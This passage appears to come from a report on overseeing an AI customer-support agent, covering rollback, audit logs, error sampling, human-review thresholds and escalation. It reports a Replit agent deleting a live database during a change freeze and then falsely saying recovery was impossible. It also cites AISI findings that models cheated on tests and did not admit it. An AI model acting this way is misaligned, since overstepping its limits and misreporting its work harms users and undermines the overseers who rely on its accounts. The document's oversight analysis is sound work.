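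Perera and colleagues report that agents with RAC succeeded in 100% of simulated retail tasks and 97% of airline tasks, compared with 90% and 82% for an ordinary agent. Declining a task without leaving side effects also counted as success. In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, then cancel the first two bookings when the third was made to fail. The agent with RAC did this in two of three runs, but in none of three with a stronger model. In these runs, a model had to work out which action reversed which. The retailer could write those pairs by hand because its agent uses only a few tools.

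These tests have a limitation for customer support because their faults are technical failures, which usually produce an error message that can trigger the recovery. A $90 refund for a $60 lamp goes through normally and produces no error message. The retailer's harder problem is often detecting such mistakes, which the tests don't measure.

Reports from real use are less encouraging. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined 38 coding tools and agent platforms and found 128 public reports of someone using a recovery feature, such as undo, logs or approval steps, in real work. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and the rest were unclear. Of the reports on rollback, 1 in 15 described a full recovery. In one case, a user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes with it. In another, Kilo Code reversed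 the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

Hapuarachchi warns against reading these numbers as failure rates, because most came from complaints on GitHub, where programmers report faults. They do show that an undo button can lose somebody's work even when it functions as designed. None of the 38 products offered compensating actions for changes in outside systems, so a retailer would have to build the ones it needs for refunds.

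### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the agent and had ordered a freeze on all changes.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data was gone. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a copy of an article from The Register, quotes Lemkin as saying that the agent called a rollback "impossible in this case" because it had destroyed every version of the database, but that he tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Fortune describes this as a manual recovery.

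Replit had advertised this ability two months earlier. Soto (2025) explains in *Replit App History* that Replit could restore an app's code and data to an earlier moment, typically within the past seven days. Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, published the post before the deletion, so it doesn't establish which feature restored Lemkin's data.

The case met the conditions for rollback. Lemkin noticed the loss quickly, posting about it on July 18 and reporting a successful rollback the next day. A usable copy of the data had survived the agent's commands. Neither news report mentions an outsider who had relied on the emptied database. If Lemkin had believed the agent and spent two weeks rebuilding the records, the saved history might have expired.

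An agent's statement about recovery is therefore weak evidence, like its other explanations of its own work. The retailer should give employees written recovery instructions and store backups where the agent can't delete them.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent only plans. According to Replit's current instructions, live databases have a seven-day history, which users can shorten or turn off. Restoring a live database replaces the current data, and the user can't then return to the newer data. If an error happened at 11 a.m. and a retailer restored the 9 a.m. data by mistake, it would lose two hours of orders. Users can view the old data before restoring it, which makes this mistake easier to avoid.

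### Does easy rollback encourage riskier delegation?

People may give an agent more dangerous work if they believe they can undo its mistakes. Companies sell rollback on this basis. Soto promises that Replit users can experiment "without fear" because they can always roll back. Lemkin returned to Replit on July 19 and reported the next day that the agent had broken another freeze. That is one person's experience, and none of the studies above measured whether being able to undo actions changes what people delegate.

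GoEx and YoloFS are meant to allow some extra delegation by letting agents act without asking first. This is reasonable when the undo works. The danger is that people rely on the undo for actions it doesn't cover.

The retailer's agent makes five serious errors a day. Suppose rollback fully repairs 80% of them, leaving one. If the retailer responds by removing other checks and serious errors rise to 25 a day, five remain unrepaired, as many as before it had rollback, and it has 20 repairs to make each day. The retailer could look for this effect by recording whether managers raise refund limits or skip reviews after they get an undo button.

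## What can an audit find, and how soon?

An audit can find common errors within days, but a rare error can take weeks to appear in a random sample. If 1 in 1,000 of the agent's actions is a serious error and the retailer checks 100 of its 5,000 daily actions, it needs a month to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and about 150 will have happened by then. The retailer can often find one much sooner by checking the riskiest actions first or by having an AI model grade every action. All of these methods need records with the right details, preferably ones that a source other than the agent can confirm.

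### What to record

Suppose an auditor is looking into the mistaken $600 refund for a $60 lamp.

| Part of the record | Example | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The customer's message and login | Whether this customer asked for a refund |
| The data the agent saw | A copy of the order, with the $60 price | Whether the agent misread the order or the order was wrong |
| The action and its details | Refund tool, order number, $600, receiving card | How much the agent tried to pay, and to whom |
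| The permission | The rule, automated check or employee that allowed it | Which safeguard failed |
| The result | The payment system's confirmation and the time | Whether the money left |
| The versions | Model, refund policy and software rules in force | Which other actions may have the same fault |

The software should store a copy of the order instead of a link to it, because an employee may edit the order later. It should also keep the steps in sequence. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent logs, assesses harm across a sequence of actions rather than one action at a time. Four $100 refunds may each look fine until an auditor sees that they were for the same order.

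Published lists of what to log are incomplete. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft standard for AI agents, requires logs to include the agent's identity, the tool, the action requested, the decision to allow it and the time, among other things, but not the action's details. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, criticizes a closely related draft for the same omission. A log that met only this minimum could show that the agent paid a refund, but not that it was for $600.

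### Why an unaltered log can be wrong

Companies often protect logs with a hash chain. Each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so if someone edits an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. Someone who controls the whole log could still hide the edit by recomputing all the later codes, unless an outsider holds a copy of a recent one.

A hash chain protects an entry only after the software writes it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the coding tool Aider a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs Aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model hadn't written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

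Records can also be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, another coding tool, rejects a model's reply if it contains several tool calls, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Dai and colleagues found the gaps because they kept a second log outside the tool. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

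Comparing two independent logs works much better. In a test on new runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

The retailer's payment provider already keeps a second record of its refunds, and software can compare that record with the agent's log every night. If the provider lists a refund that the log lacks, the log is incomplete or someone else used the account. If the log lists a refund that the provider lacks, the customer may still be waiting for the money. Zhao gives a similar invented example, in which a mail server shows four emails from an agent's account but the agent's signed log shows only three. The auditor can't tell who sent the fourth because people share the account. To avoid the same problem, the retailer should give its agent a separate login with the payment provider.

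Records of human approval should likewise come from the approval application, not from the agent. But matching the records shows only what happened. The $600 refund would appear in both lists, and an auditor would still have to compare it with the price of the lamp.

### Actions are better evidence than explanations

A payment provider can confirm that the agent sent $600, but nobody outside the model can confirm why.

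The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked at what models say after breaking the rules of its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models didn't consistently admit to trying to cheat when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning they wrote during the tests often didn't mention the cheating either. Some may have misunderstood the rules, so a false explanation isn't proof of deceit. The tests also put models in unusual situations, and a refund agent has fewer ways to cheat.

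Explanations can still be useful leads. If the agent writes that a photo showed a broken lamp, the auditor can open the photo. But readers tend to overestimate how much of their evidence has support beyond the agent's own words. Dai and colleagues had three AI models read agent records, quote the evidence for their conclusions and label where each quotation came from. The models overestimated the share of quotations with such support by 18 to 55 percentage points.

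### How many actions to check

If a share p of actions are errors, a randomly chosen action is correct with probability 1 − p, and n randomly chosen actions are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the retailer must check enough actions to reduce that probability to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when errors are rare, n is about 3/p.

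The exact answer for the retailer's serious errors, which occur in 1 in 1,000 actions, is 2,995. The table assumes that the retailer checks 100 of its 5,000 actions a day.

| Frequency of the error | Actions to check | Time needed | Errors in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 149 | 1.5 days | About 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 days | About 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 300 days | About 150 |

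The last column is the same in every row because the retailer checks 2% of its actions, so each error has a 2% chance of being sampled, however rare that kind of error is. Checking 1,000 actions a day would reduce that number from 150 to about 15, but would take ten times the work.

A 95% chance is a demanding target, and the retailer has an even chance of finding its first serious error after reviewing 693 actions, which takes about a week. These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every error in the sample. A reviewer who recognizes only half of them finds one in every 2,000 actions on average. For a 95% chance of finding one, the retailer then needs to review 5,990 actions over 60 days, during which the agent makes about 300 serious errors.

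### What a clean trial proves

If the retailer checks n actions and finds no errors, it can use the same formula in reverse to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of finding no errors would be less than 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small medical trials.

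If a trial of 1,000 actions contains no serious errors, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 15 a day at the retailer's volume. An agent that makes five a day would pass this trial 37% of the time.

The sample sizes used in ordinary auditing can be far too small to find rare, serious errors. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), guidance from the inspector general of the US housing department, suggests testing at least 65 items for an important requirement when the auditor can tolerate a 5% error rate. A sample of 65 actions has only a 6% chance of including at least one of the retailer's serious errors.

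A sample that contains errors is still useful, but each error raises the upper limit on the error rate. In McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reprints figures from an accountants' guide, the limit for a sample of 300 items is 1.0% with no errors, 1.6% with one, and 2.1% with two.

The retailer can use these limits when it considers giving the agent more freedom. Suppose employees approve 40 refunds a day between $100 and $500, and a careful check of 300 of the agent's proposals finds no mistakes. Up to 1% of proposals could still be wrong. If the retailer stopped reviewing them, it could expect up to 0.4 mistakes a day. Each would cost at most $500, so the average loss would be at most $200 a day, which the retailer can compare with the cost of the reviews.

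That estimate depends on how well the reviewers check. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the reviewers recognize only half the mistakes, the limit doubles to $400 a day.

The sample must also resemble the work the agent will do next. A clean record on refunds is little evidence that the agent will handle changes to account email addresses correctly, and HUD OIG tells auditors to sample each requirement separately. A new model version also weakens the earlier evidence. Giving the agent wider powers can weaken it further, since dishonest customers may ask for larger refunds once they learn that nobody reviews them.

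### Looking where errors are likely

The retailer can find serious errors much faster if it knows roughly where they are. Suppose four of the five serious errors each day are among 200 changes to account email addresses. If a reviewer checks 90 of those changes on the first day, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the 90 is a serious error.

That leaves time for ten random checks among the other 4,800 actions, which include one serious error a day. At that pace the retailer would need almost four years for a 95% chance of finding one of these errors. Targeted sampling therefore depends on a good guess about where the errors are, and some random checks are worth keeping in case the guess is wrong. The retailer also shouldn't treat the error rate among targeted actions as the rate for all actions.

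Complaints cost nothing to collect and can arrive within minutes, for example when a customer can't log in to their account. But customers who receive too much money rarely complain, so complaints are a poor measure of how often errors happen. Drug regulators have the same problem with the side-effect reports that patients and doctors submit voluntarily. They advise against estimating a side effect's frequency from such reports, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If the AI agent also answers complaints, the retailer should have it pass any about its own actions to an employee.

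Alerts on unusual volume catch sudden faults. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that companies run alerts on their audit data to support their response to incidents. If the retailer normally pays about 20 refunds an hour, an alert at 40 would reveal within an hour that a faulty update had tripled the number. A busy sale might also set off the alert, and it wouldn't detect five serious errors spread over a day, because they barely change the total.

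### AI graders

An AI model can read the record of every action, which no team of human reviewers would have time to do. It can also use information that wasn't available when the action ran, such as a later complaint.

A grader that catches 60% of serious errors and wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions would flag about 53 actions a day, including three serious errors, and a reviewer could check them all. A random sample of 100 actions each day would contain a serious error only about once every ten days.

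When Dai and colleagues gave three AI models the records of coding tasks, along with the failing test and the final code changes, the models correctly named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs. With only the final code, they named it in 17% of runs or fewer. Human graders were stricter than the AI models that scored these answers, so the true rates may be lower.

The models did much worse at noticing that someone had altered a record. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the clean ones. People did no better, identifying 37% and wrongly suspecting 10% by majority vote among three readers. The researchers had made the alterations hard to spot, so cruder ones might be easier to find. Neither test involved refunds, so the retailer would have to measure its grader's accuracy on its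 own records.

AISI used an AI model to search its test transcripts for cheating and compared the results with examples people had found. It treats the counts as minimums because the model may miss cases. The retailer should treat its grader's count the same way.

Random checks are a slow way to measure what a grader misses. In the retailer's example, two serious errors remain among each day's 4,947 unflagged actions. A reviewer would have to check about 7,400 such actions for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, which would take about five months at 50 a day.

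Some problems may also become harder for graders to detect as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Planted errors can test auditors and AI graders as well as the employees who approve refunds, without waiting several months. If the retailer adds five false records to the 100 that a reviewer checks each day, it will have 100 test cases after 20 working days. It can then divide its 3/n limit by the measured catch rate. If the reviewer catches 60% of the false records, a clean sample of 3,000 actions would support a limit of about 0.17% instead of 0.1%.

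Airports test their staff this way by projecting images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real bags. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

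But 34% of the images looked unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through another object. If screeners recognize a fake by its flaws, their score will overstate how well they find real weapons. The retailer's planted records therefore need normal order numbers and plausible customer messages. They also need a hidden label, so nobody charges a real customer to correct a refund that never happened.

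Planted errors can also make reviewers more alert. People miss more targets when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of images. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra images that contained a T and gave feedback after each one. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the planted images.

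Finding a letter is much simpler than auditing a refund, so the benefit may be smaller at the retailer. If it carries over, the retailer should plant every kind of error it wants reviewers to find, including stolen accounts. The measured catch rate would apply only while the retailer keeps planting errors, because reviewers may become less alert when errors are rare again.

### From finding an error to correcting it

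Some laws require companies to keep logs, but a log that nobody reads doesn't prevent errors. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm when a detection triggers an automatic safeguard or a human review. The retailer therefore has to decide who receives each finding, how quickly they must respond and whether they can switch off a tool without asking a manager.

The response to an error should include finding its cause, as HUD OIG requires auditors to do whenever they find an exception. Suppose a reviewer finds that the agent refunded a lamp's full price to a customer who had used a discount code. The retailer can search its log for every refund on a discounted order under the same policy version. One error found in a small sample may then help the retailer find hundreds of others within minutes, and employees can reverse the refunds that are still reversible.

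The retailer must also correct the rule or instruction that caused the error, or the agent will keep repeating it. If one fault causes all five serious errors a day and the reviewer waits 30 days to report it at a monthly meeting, the agent will make another 150 serious errors.

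## Which actions should wait for a person?

An action should wait for a person when the loss that person is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of asking them. For the online retailer's refunds, review breaks even at a loss of about $150 if reviewers catch half of the wrong refunds, and about $551 if they catch 13.6%. Reviewing every action would take about 24 employees and could stop fewer errors than reviewing a few well-chosen actions.

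### The common rule

Government agencies and software companies mostly agree that a person should approve actions that could do serious harm or can't be undone. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a payment above a set amount. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, ASD (2026), recommends approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions". According to Cybersecurity Dive, joint guidance from several cybersecurity agencies recommends it "where the cost of error is high", such as when an agent deletes critical records.

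AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* adds a middle level, in which medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified. Low-risk, reversible actions run without approval, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval.

This advice works for clear cases, such as wiping a database, but many irreversible actions are minor. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from an Australian gym's waiting list and couldn't undo it. The retailer can't unsend its emails either, and holding them all for approval would halt customer support.

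People also disagree about what they can undo, as the tool ratings by Waghmare and Sufi showed. The common rule doesn't account for how often the agent gets an action wrong or whether a reviewer would notice the mistake.

### What a review is worth

Let q be the chance that an action is wrong and L the loss if it is. Let u be the share of that loss the company later recovers, d the reviewer's catch rate, and c the cost of one review, including any delay. Without review, the company loses q × L × (1 − u) per action on average. A reviewer prevents a share d of that loss, so review pays when

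q × d × L × (1 − u) > c

Suppose a review takes two minutes of an employee's time at $45 an hour, and the delay costs nothing, so c is $1.50. As before, 2% of refunds are wrong. We also assume the retailer never gets the money back, so u is 0. If reviewers catch half the errors, each review prevents an average loss of 1% of L, so it saves more than it costs when L is above $150. At a catch rate of 13.6%, that threshold rises to about $551. The 13.6% rate comes from Anthropic's test of people approving coding commands and isn't a prediction of how refund reviewers would perform. We use it only to show how sensitive the threshold is to d.

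L is the loss, which may be smaller than the refund. If the agent refunds $200 when the customer was owed $160, the retailer loses $40. If wrong refunds overpay by half their amount on average, a loss of $150 corresponds to a refund of $300.

Reviewers also reject some correct refunds, and those customers complain, wait or shop elsewhere. If reviewers reject a share f of correct actions and each such mistake costs k, review is worthwhile only if it prevents an average loss greater than c + (1 − q) × f × k, where c is the cost of a review and q is the share of actions that are wrong. For example, if 2% of refunds are wrong and reviewers reject 5% of the correct ones at a cost of $20 each, these mistakes add an average of $0.98 to the cost of each review.

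| Reviewers' catch rate | Smallest loss worth reviewing | The same, if they also reject 5% of correct refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $75 | $124 |
| 75% | $100 | $165 |
| 50% | $150 | $248 |
| 13.6% | $551 | $912 |

The $100 approval limit in the earlier examples therefore makes sense only if reviewers catch at least three-quarters of the wrong refunds and rarely reject correct ones.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an error by more than c ÷ L, after counting mistakes the reviewer introduces. If reviewed refunds are wrong as often as unreviewed ones, review isn't justified, however large the potential loss.

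The threshold also rises as the agent improves. If the share of wrong refunds falls from 2% to 0.5%, reviewers who catch half of them are worth their cost only for losses above $600. An automated check also raises the threshold, because reviewers then add value only by catching errors that the check misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught 6 of those 116. If 2% of refunds were wrong and reviewers caught only 6 of every 1,053 wrong refunds that a check would have missed, review would be worth its cost only for losses above about $13,000.

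### Six actions compared

The table applies the rule to six of the retailer's actions, with invented figures and a catch rate of 50%.

| Action | q | L | u | Average loss a review prevents | Worth $1.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 refund | 2% | $60 | 0% | $0.60 | No |
| $400 refund | 2% | $400 | 0% | $4.00 | Yes |
| Delivery address change | 1% | $80 | 90% | $0.04 | No |
| Account email change | 2% | $1,000 | 20% | $8.00 | Yes |
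| Message to one customer | 2% | $10 | 0% | $0.10 | No |
| Message to every customer | 1% | $20,000 | 0% | $100.00 | Yes |

Both kinds of message are irreversible, but only the mass mailing needs approval. If the catch rate were 13.6%, only the decision on the $400 refund would change, because a review would then prevent an average loss of $1.09. The retailer can therefore decide most of these cases without knowing the catch rate precisely, and should measure it mainly to set the refund limit.

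The rule treats each action separately, but one error can lead to others. If the agent wrongly records a coffee machine as returned, it may then refund the customer and offer the missing machine for sale. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by assuming that each unreviewed action does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions rises. In its example, the harm per action starts at a third of the cost of review, so a company that ignored the spread of errors would review nothing. The cheapest policy in the model is to review about a fifth of actions. That share depends on an assumed rate of spread, which the retailer would have to estimate from its own records.

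### How many reviewers it would take

Reviewing all 5,000 daily actions at two minutes each takes 167 hours, or about 24 people working seven hours, and costs $7,500 a day. If the purpose is to stop the five serious errors and reviewers catch half of them, the retailer pays $3,000 for each one stopped. If they catch 13.6%, it pays about $11,000 for each.

Choosing which actions to review greatly reduces the cost. In the audit example, four of the five serious errors were among 200 changes to account email addresses. One person can review those changes in just under seven hours. At a 50% catch rate, the retailer spends $300 a day to stop two errors, or $150 each. Reviewing the other 4,800 actions would cost $7,200 a day and stop one serious error every two days, or $14,400 each.

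If the retailer has a fixed number of reviewer hours, it should start with the actions where review saves the most and stop when the next review would cost more than it saves. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that this minimizes total cost when every review uses the same amount of capacity.

How long an action waits for approval depends on how busy the reviewers are. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies a standard queueing formula to people who check AI output. Suppose requests reach one reviewer at random and take two minutes each to review on average, with a standard deviation of two minutes. If the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a request waits an average of eight minutes before the reviewer starts on it. At 95%, the average wait is 38 minutes, and it grows without limit if requests arrive as fast as the reviewer can handle them.

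If the wait costs the retailer $1 in customer goodwill, c is $2.50 and the refund threshold rises from $150 to $250. Bartolucci and Vivo's model gives the same result in general. When the queue is long, it is rational to check fewer outputs and spend less time on each. If a retailer hires too few reviewers, they may therefore lower their standards during a sale, when a faulty refund rule would do the most damage.

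### Why reviewing everything can stop fewer errors

The calculations so far use a fixed catch rate, but the rate may depend on how many cases reviewers see. Reviewers who check only the 200 email changes see four serious errors a day instead of five. They still stop more errors if the smaller workload raises their catch rate by more than a quarter, for example from 13.6% to above 17%. The catch rate in Anthropic's test changed by more than that over a long session, so such an increase is plausible.

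Besides reducing fatigue, reviewing only selected actions makes errors more common among the cases reviewers see. Serious errors occur in 1 in 1,000 of the retailer's actions overall but in 1 in 50 of the email changes. People are better at spotting things that appear more often.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who grew tired while checking 125 difficult coding actions. The reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then lost two percentage points of accuracy with each further review until accuracy reached 20%. Of the dangerous actions, 57% got through when the reviewer checked every action, and 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions. With a reviewer who tired only after 50 reviews, 39% got through when every action was checked, and 22% when only the riskiest 72% were.

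Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't measure it in people, so the simulation shows that extra review can backfire if people tire this way, but not how many requests a real reviewer can handle. A shorter list of requests helps only if reviewers are willing to refuse them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks to limit fatigue, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the AI's output gets approved. For example, a retailer that pays reviewers for each case they close gives them a reason to click "approve".

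### Escalating when the model is unsure

The rule would work better with a separate q for each action, because an average error rate doesn't distinguish easy cases from hard ones. One idea is to have the model rate its confidence in each action and send the action to a person when that confidence is low.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that if the person is always right, a model should escalate whenever its chance of being correct is below 1 − c ÷ L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the loss from a wrong action. For a $400 refund and a $1.50 review, the threshold is 99.6%, or 99.25% if the reviewer catches only half the errors. This standard is demanding because the agent has to distinguish a 1% chance of error from a 0.5% chance.

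The agent also has to be well calibrated, so that when it gives refunds a 95% chance of being correct, 95% of them are. Suppose it is right about 95% of a certain kind of $400 refund but reports 99.9%. The retailer pays them all without review and loses an average of $20 on each, when a $1.50 review would have saved $10. A model that underestimates its accuracy also wastes money, by sending reviewers cases it could have handled.

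DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting canceled hotel bookings and loan approvals. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction method was, then asked whether to act or escalate. At an accuracy of 53%, GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate. For GPT-5-nano, from the same family, that threshold was 91%. Two other models were so cautious that their estimated thresholds exceeded 100%. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the conditions. Stronger models have replaced these, but a retailer that changes models could still change its escalation rate without meaning to.

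Coding agents have made even larger errors in judging their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had each model judge its own finished work on 100 difficult programming tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate when the true rate was 35%, and Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% when the true rate was 22%. Asking the models to look for bugs made them less confident, but GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell about equally on successes and failures, so its new estimates were no better at showing which work to review.

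If a model is overconfident but still more confident in correct actions than in wrong ones, the retailer can correct the stated confidence using its own records. For example, if 3% of past refunds with a stated confidence of 99% were wrong, the retailer can use 3% as q for the next such refund, and recount whenever the model changes. No correction will help if the model is equally confident in right and wrong refunds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat an estimate based only on how many steps the agent had taken.

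The probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers may be a better signal than the confidence it states in words. *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) found that stated confidence was off by an average of 12.5 percentage points on simulated sales quotes, while confidence taken from the probabilities was off by 1.6. Some companies that sell access to models don't reveal these probabilities, which limits who can use them.

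The system first applied fixed pricing rules that the model couldn't override. These rules sent 42.5% of 1,512 decisions to a manager. The system settled another 38% itself and sent the remaining 19.5% to a salesperson because the model was unsure. Of the 49 risky cases that no fixed rule covered, the system passed 34 to a person and missed 15. It also escalated 90 cases to the manager unnecessarily. Checking the model's confidence caught risks that the rules had missed, but a retailer shouldn't rely on it as the only safeguard against a large loss.

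Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. Those results come from READY, a way of testing agents for business use. In *READY or Not* (2026), the achievable reliability targets depended more on the assumed quality of human review than on the agents' capability. A retailer comparing two agents should therefore ask how much review each one needs, and check how accurate its own reviewers are before relying on that estimate.

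Training can also improve a model's judgment of when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to calculate the expected cost of an error before deciding. When they told it how accurate its prediction was likely to be, it made the right choice almost every time. Without that information, it made up accuracy figures because it couldn't estimate its own error rate, and it made the right choice about 84% of the time.

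*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) instead rewarded an agent for confidence that matched its results. In text-based games, the agent became better at predicting early which tasks it would fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would fail. A refund agent trained this way might learn that exchanges are harder than simple refunds without learning which exchange it has just got wrong.

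The retailer can get some of that benefit without asking the model anything. According to *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), customer requests are harder when they involve goals that depend on one another or a fallback if the first choice isn't possible. For example, a customer might want to exchange a coffee machine for a red one if it's in stock, and otherwise get a refund. The retailer could measure the error rate for such requests separately and set a lower refund limit for them.

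### Attackers who stay below the limit

If the retailer reviews refunds above $150, dishonest customers can ask for $149. Keeping the limit secret helps only until someone finds it by trial and error. A better response is to keep updating q by reviewing a random sample of smaller refunds. If the share of refunds between $100 and $150 that are wrong rises from 2% to 6%, the threshold for that group falls to $50. Dishonest customers then have to ask for smaller amounts, so they earn less from each attempt, and the limits on each customer's total refunds restrict them further.

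Random review does little to deter fraud by itself. If the retailer reviews 10% of small refunds and catches half of the false claims among them, 95% of false claims still succeed. The retailer also needs a penalty, such as refusing automatic refunds to any customer it has caught.

An attacker can also tire reviewers on purpose. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions. These figures depend on the same assumed fatigue curve, but they give the retailer a reason to limit how many reviews one customer can trigger.

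### Disasters with no track record

The retailer has no useful estimate of q for an error that has never happened, such as the agent deleting every customer's account, but it can calculate the value of q above which review is worth the money. If the loss is $1 million and reviewers catch half of such errors, that value is 3 in a million for a $1.50 review. By the 3/n rule from the section on audits, the retailer would need a million error-free actions to show that q is below that. It won't have that many, so the action should wait for a person.

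Even then, a reviewer who catches half of such errors lets the other half through. If the agent rarely needs to delete accounts in bulk, withholding that tool is safer. An average loss is also a poor guide when one error could bankrupt the company, because savings on other actions can't make up for it.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* addresses this by allowing automatic processing only if the upper estimate of each critical error rate is below a limit set in advance. The paper shows that a system can have a better average score than another and still do worse on the measure that matters most. It also warns that similar cases don't count as independent evidence. A thousand correct refunds for the same lamp are little evidence of how the agent will handle a refund for a coffee machine.

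### Decisions that people are owed

Suppose the agent recommends closing a customer's account for fraud and is never wrong. Then q is zero, and under the cost rule nobody should review the closure. Many people would still object, because they believe a customer accused of fraud is owed a decision by a person, however accurate the agent is. A person can listen to an explanation that the policy didn't anticipate, make an exception and answer for the result.

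One reply is to treat a customer's wish for a human decision as a disadvantage of automation and weigh it against the savings. There is some evidence that customers notice whether a person or an AI is helping them. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Alibaba's AI agent took over some support chats, customer ratings for those chats fell substantially, although customers contacted support again about as often as before. The ratings don't show whether customers wanted a person or just a better conversation. And weighing the wish against savings doesn't satisfy someone who regards a human decision as a duty, because a large enough saving would always outweigh it.

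A more practical objection is that human approval may not involve much judgment. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each case and approves nearly all of them does little for the customer except add a delay. If the retailer owes someone a human decision, the reviewer needs time to consider the case and the authority to reach a different result. The retailer can provide that for a few actions a day, but not for 5,000. Reviewing five account closures a day, at 20 minutes each, would cost $75 a day.

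The retailer could also let the agent suspend an account at once and have an employee decide the case if the customer objects. This costs less and protects other customers in the meantime. It is fair only if the customer learns of the suspension, knows how to object and loses little while waiting. A day's wait may be acceptable for a customer locked out of a gift order but not for a small trader whose income depends on the account. Where the law gives someone a right to a human decision, the retailer must provide one regardless of the cost rule.

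## What has happened in customer support?

Companies now let AI answer simple support questions alone, and some let it change accounts, but they have been slower to let it pay out money. The best evidence that AI improves support comes from systems that advise employees. Most figures for automated service come from the companies that run it and rarely show how many of the AI's actions were wrong. In 2026, a failed identity check in an AI support tool at Meta let impostors take over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts.

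### Which tasks AI handles

At L'Oréal, the cosmetics company, an employee still decides who gets a discount, and AI then carries out the steps. To issue a discount code, an adviser used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes, and now types a prompt instead, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Shoppers at two of the company's brands, YSL Beauty and Kiehl's, use AI to track orders and get answers. Those tasks don't move money, but a wrong answer can still cost a company money, as when a tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's mistake.

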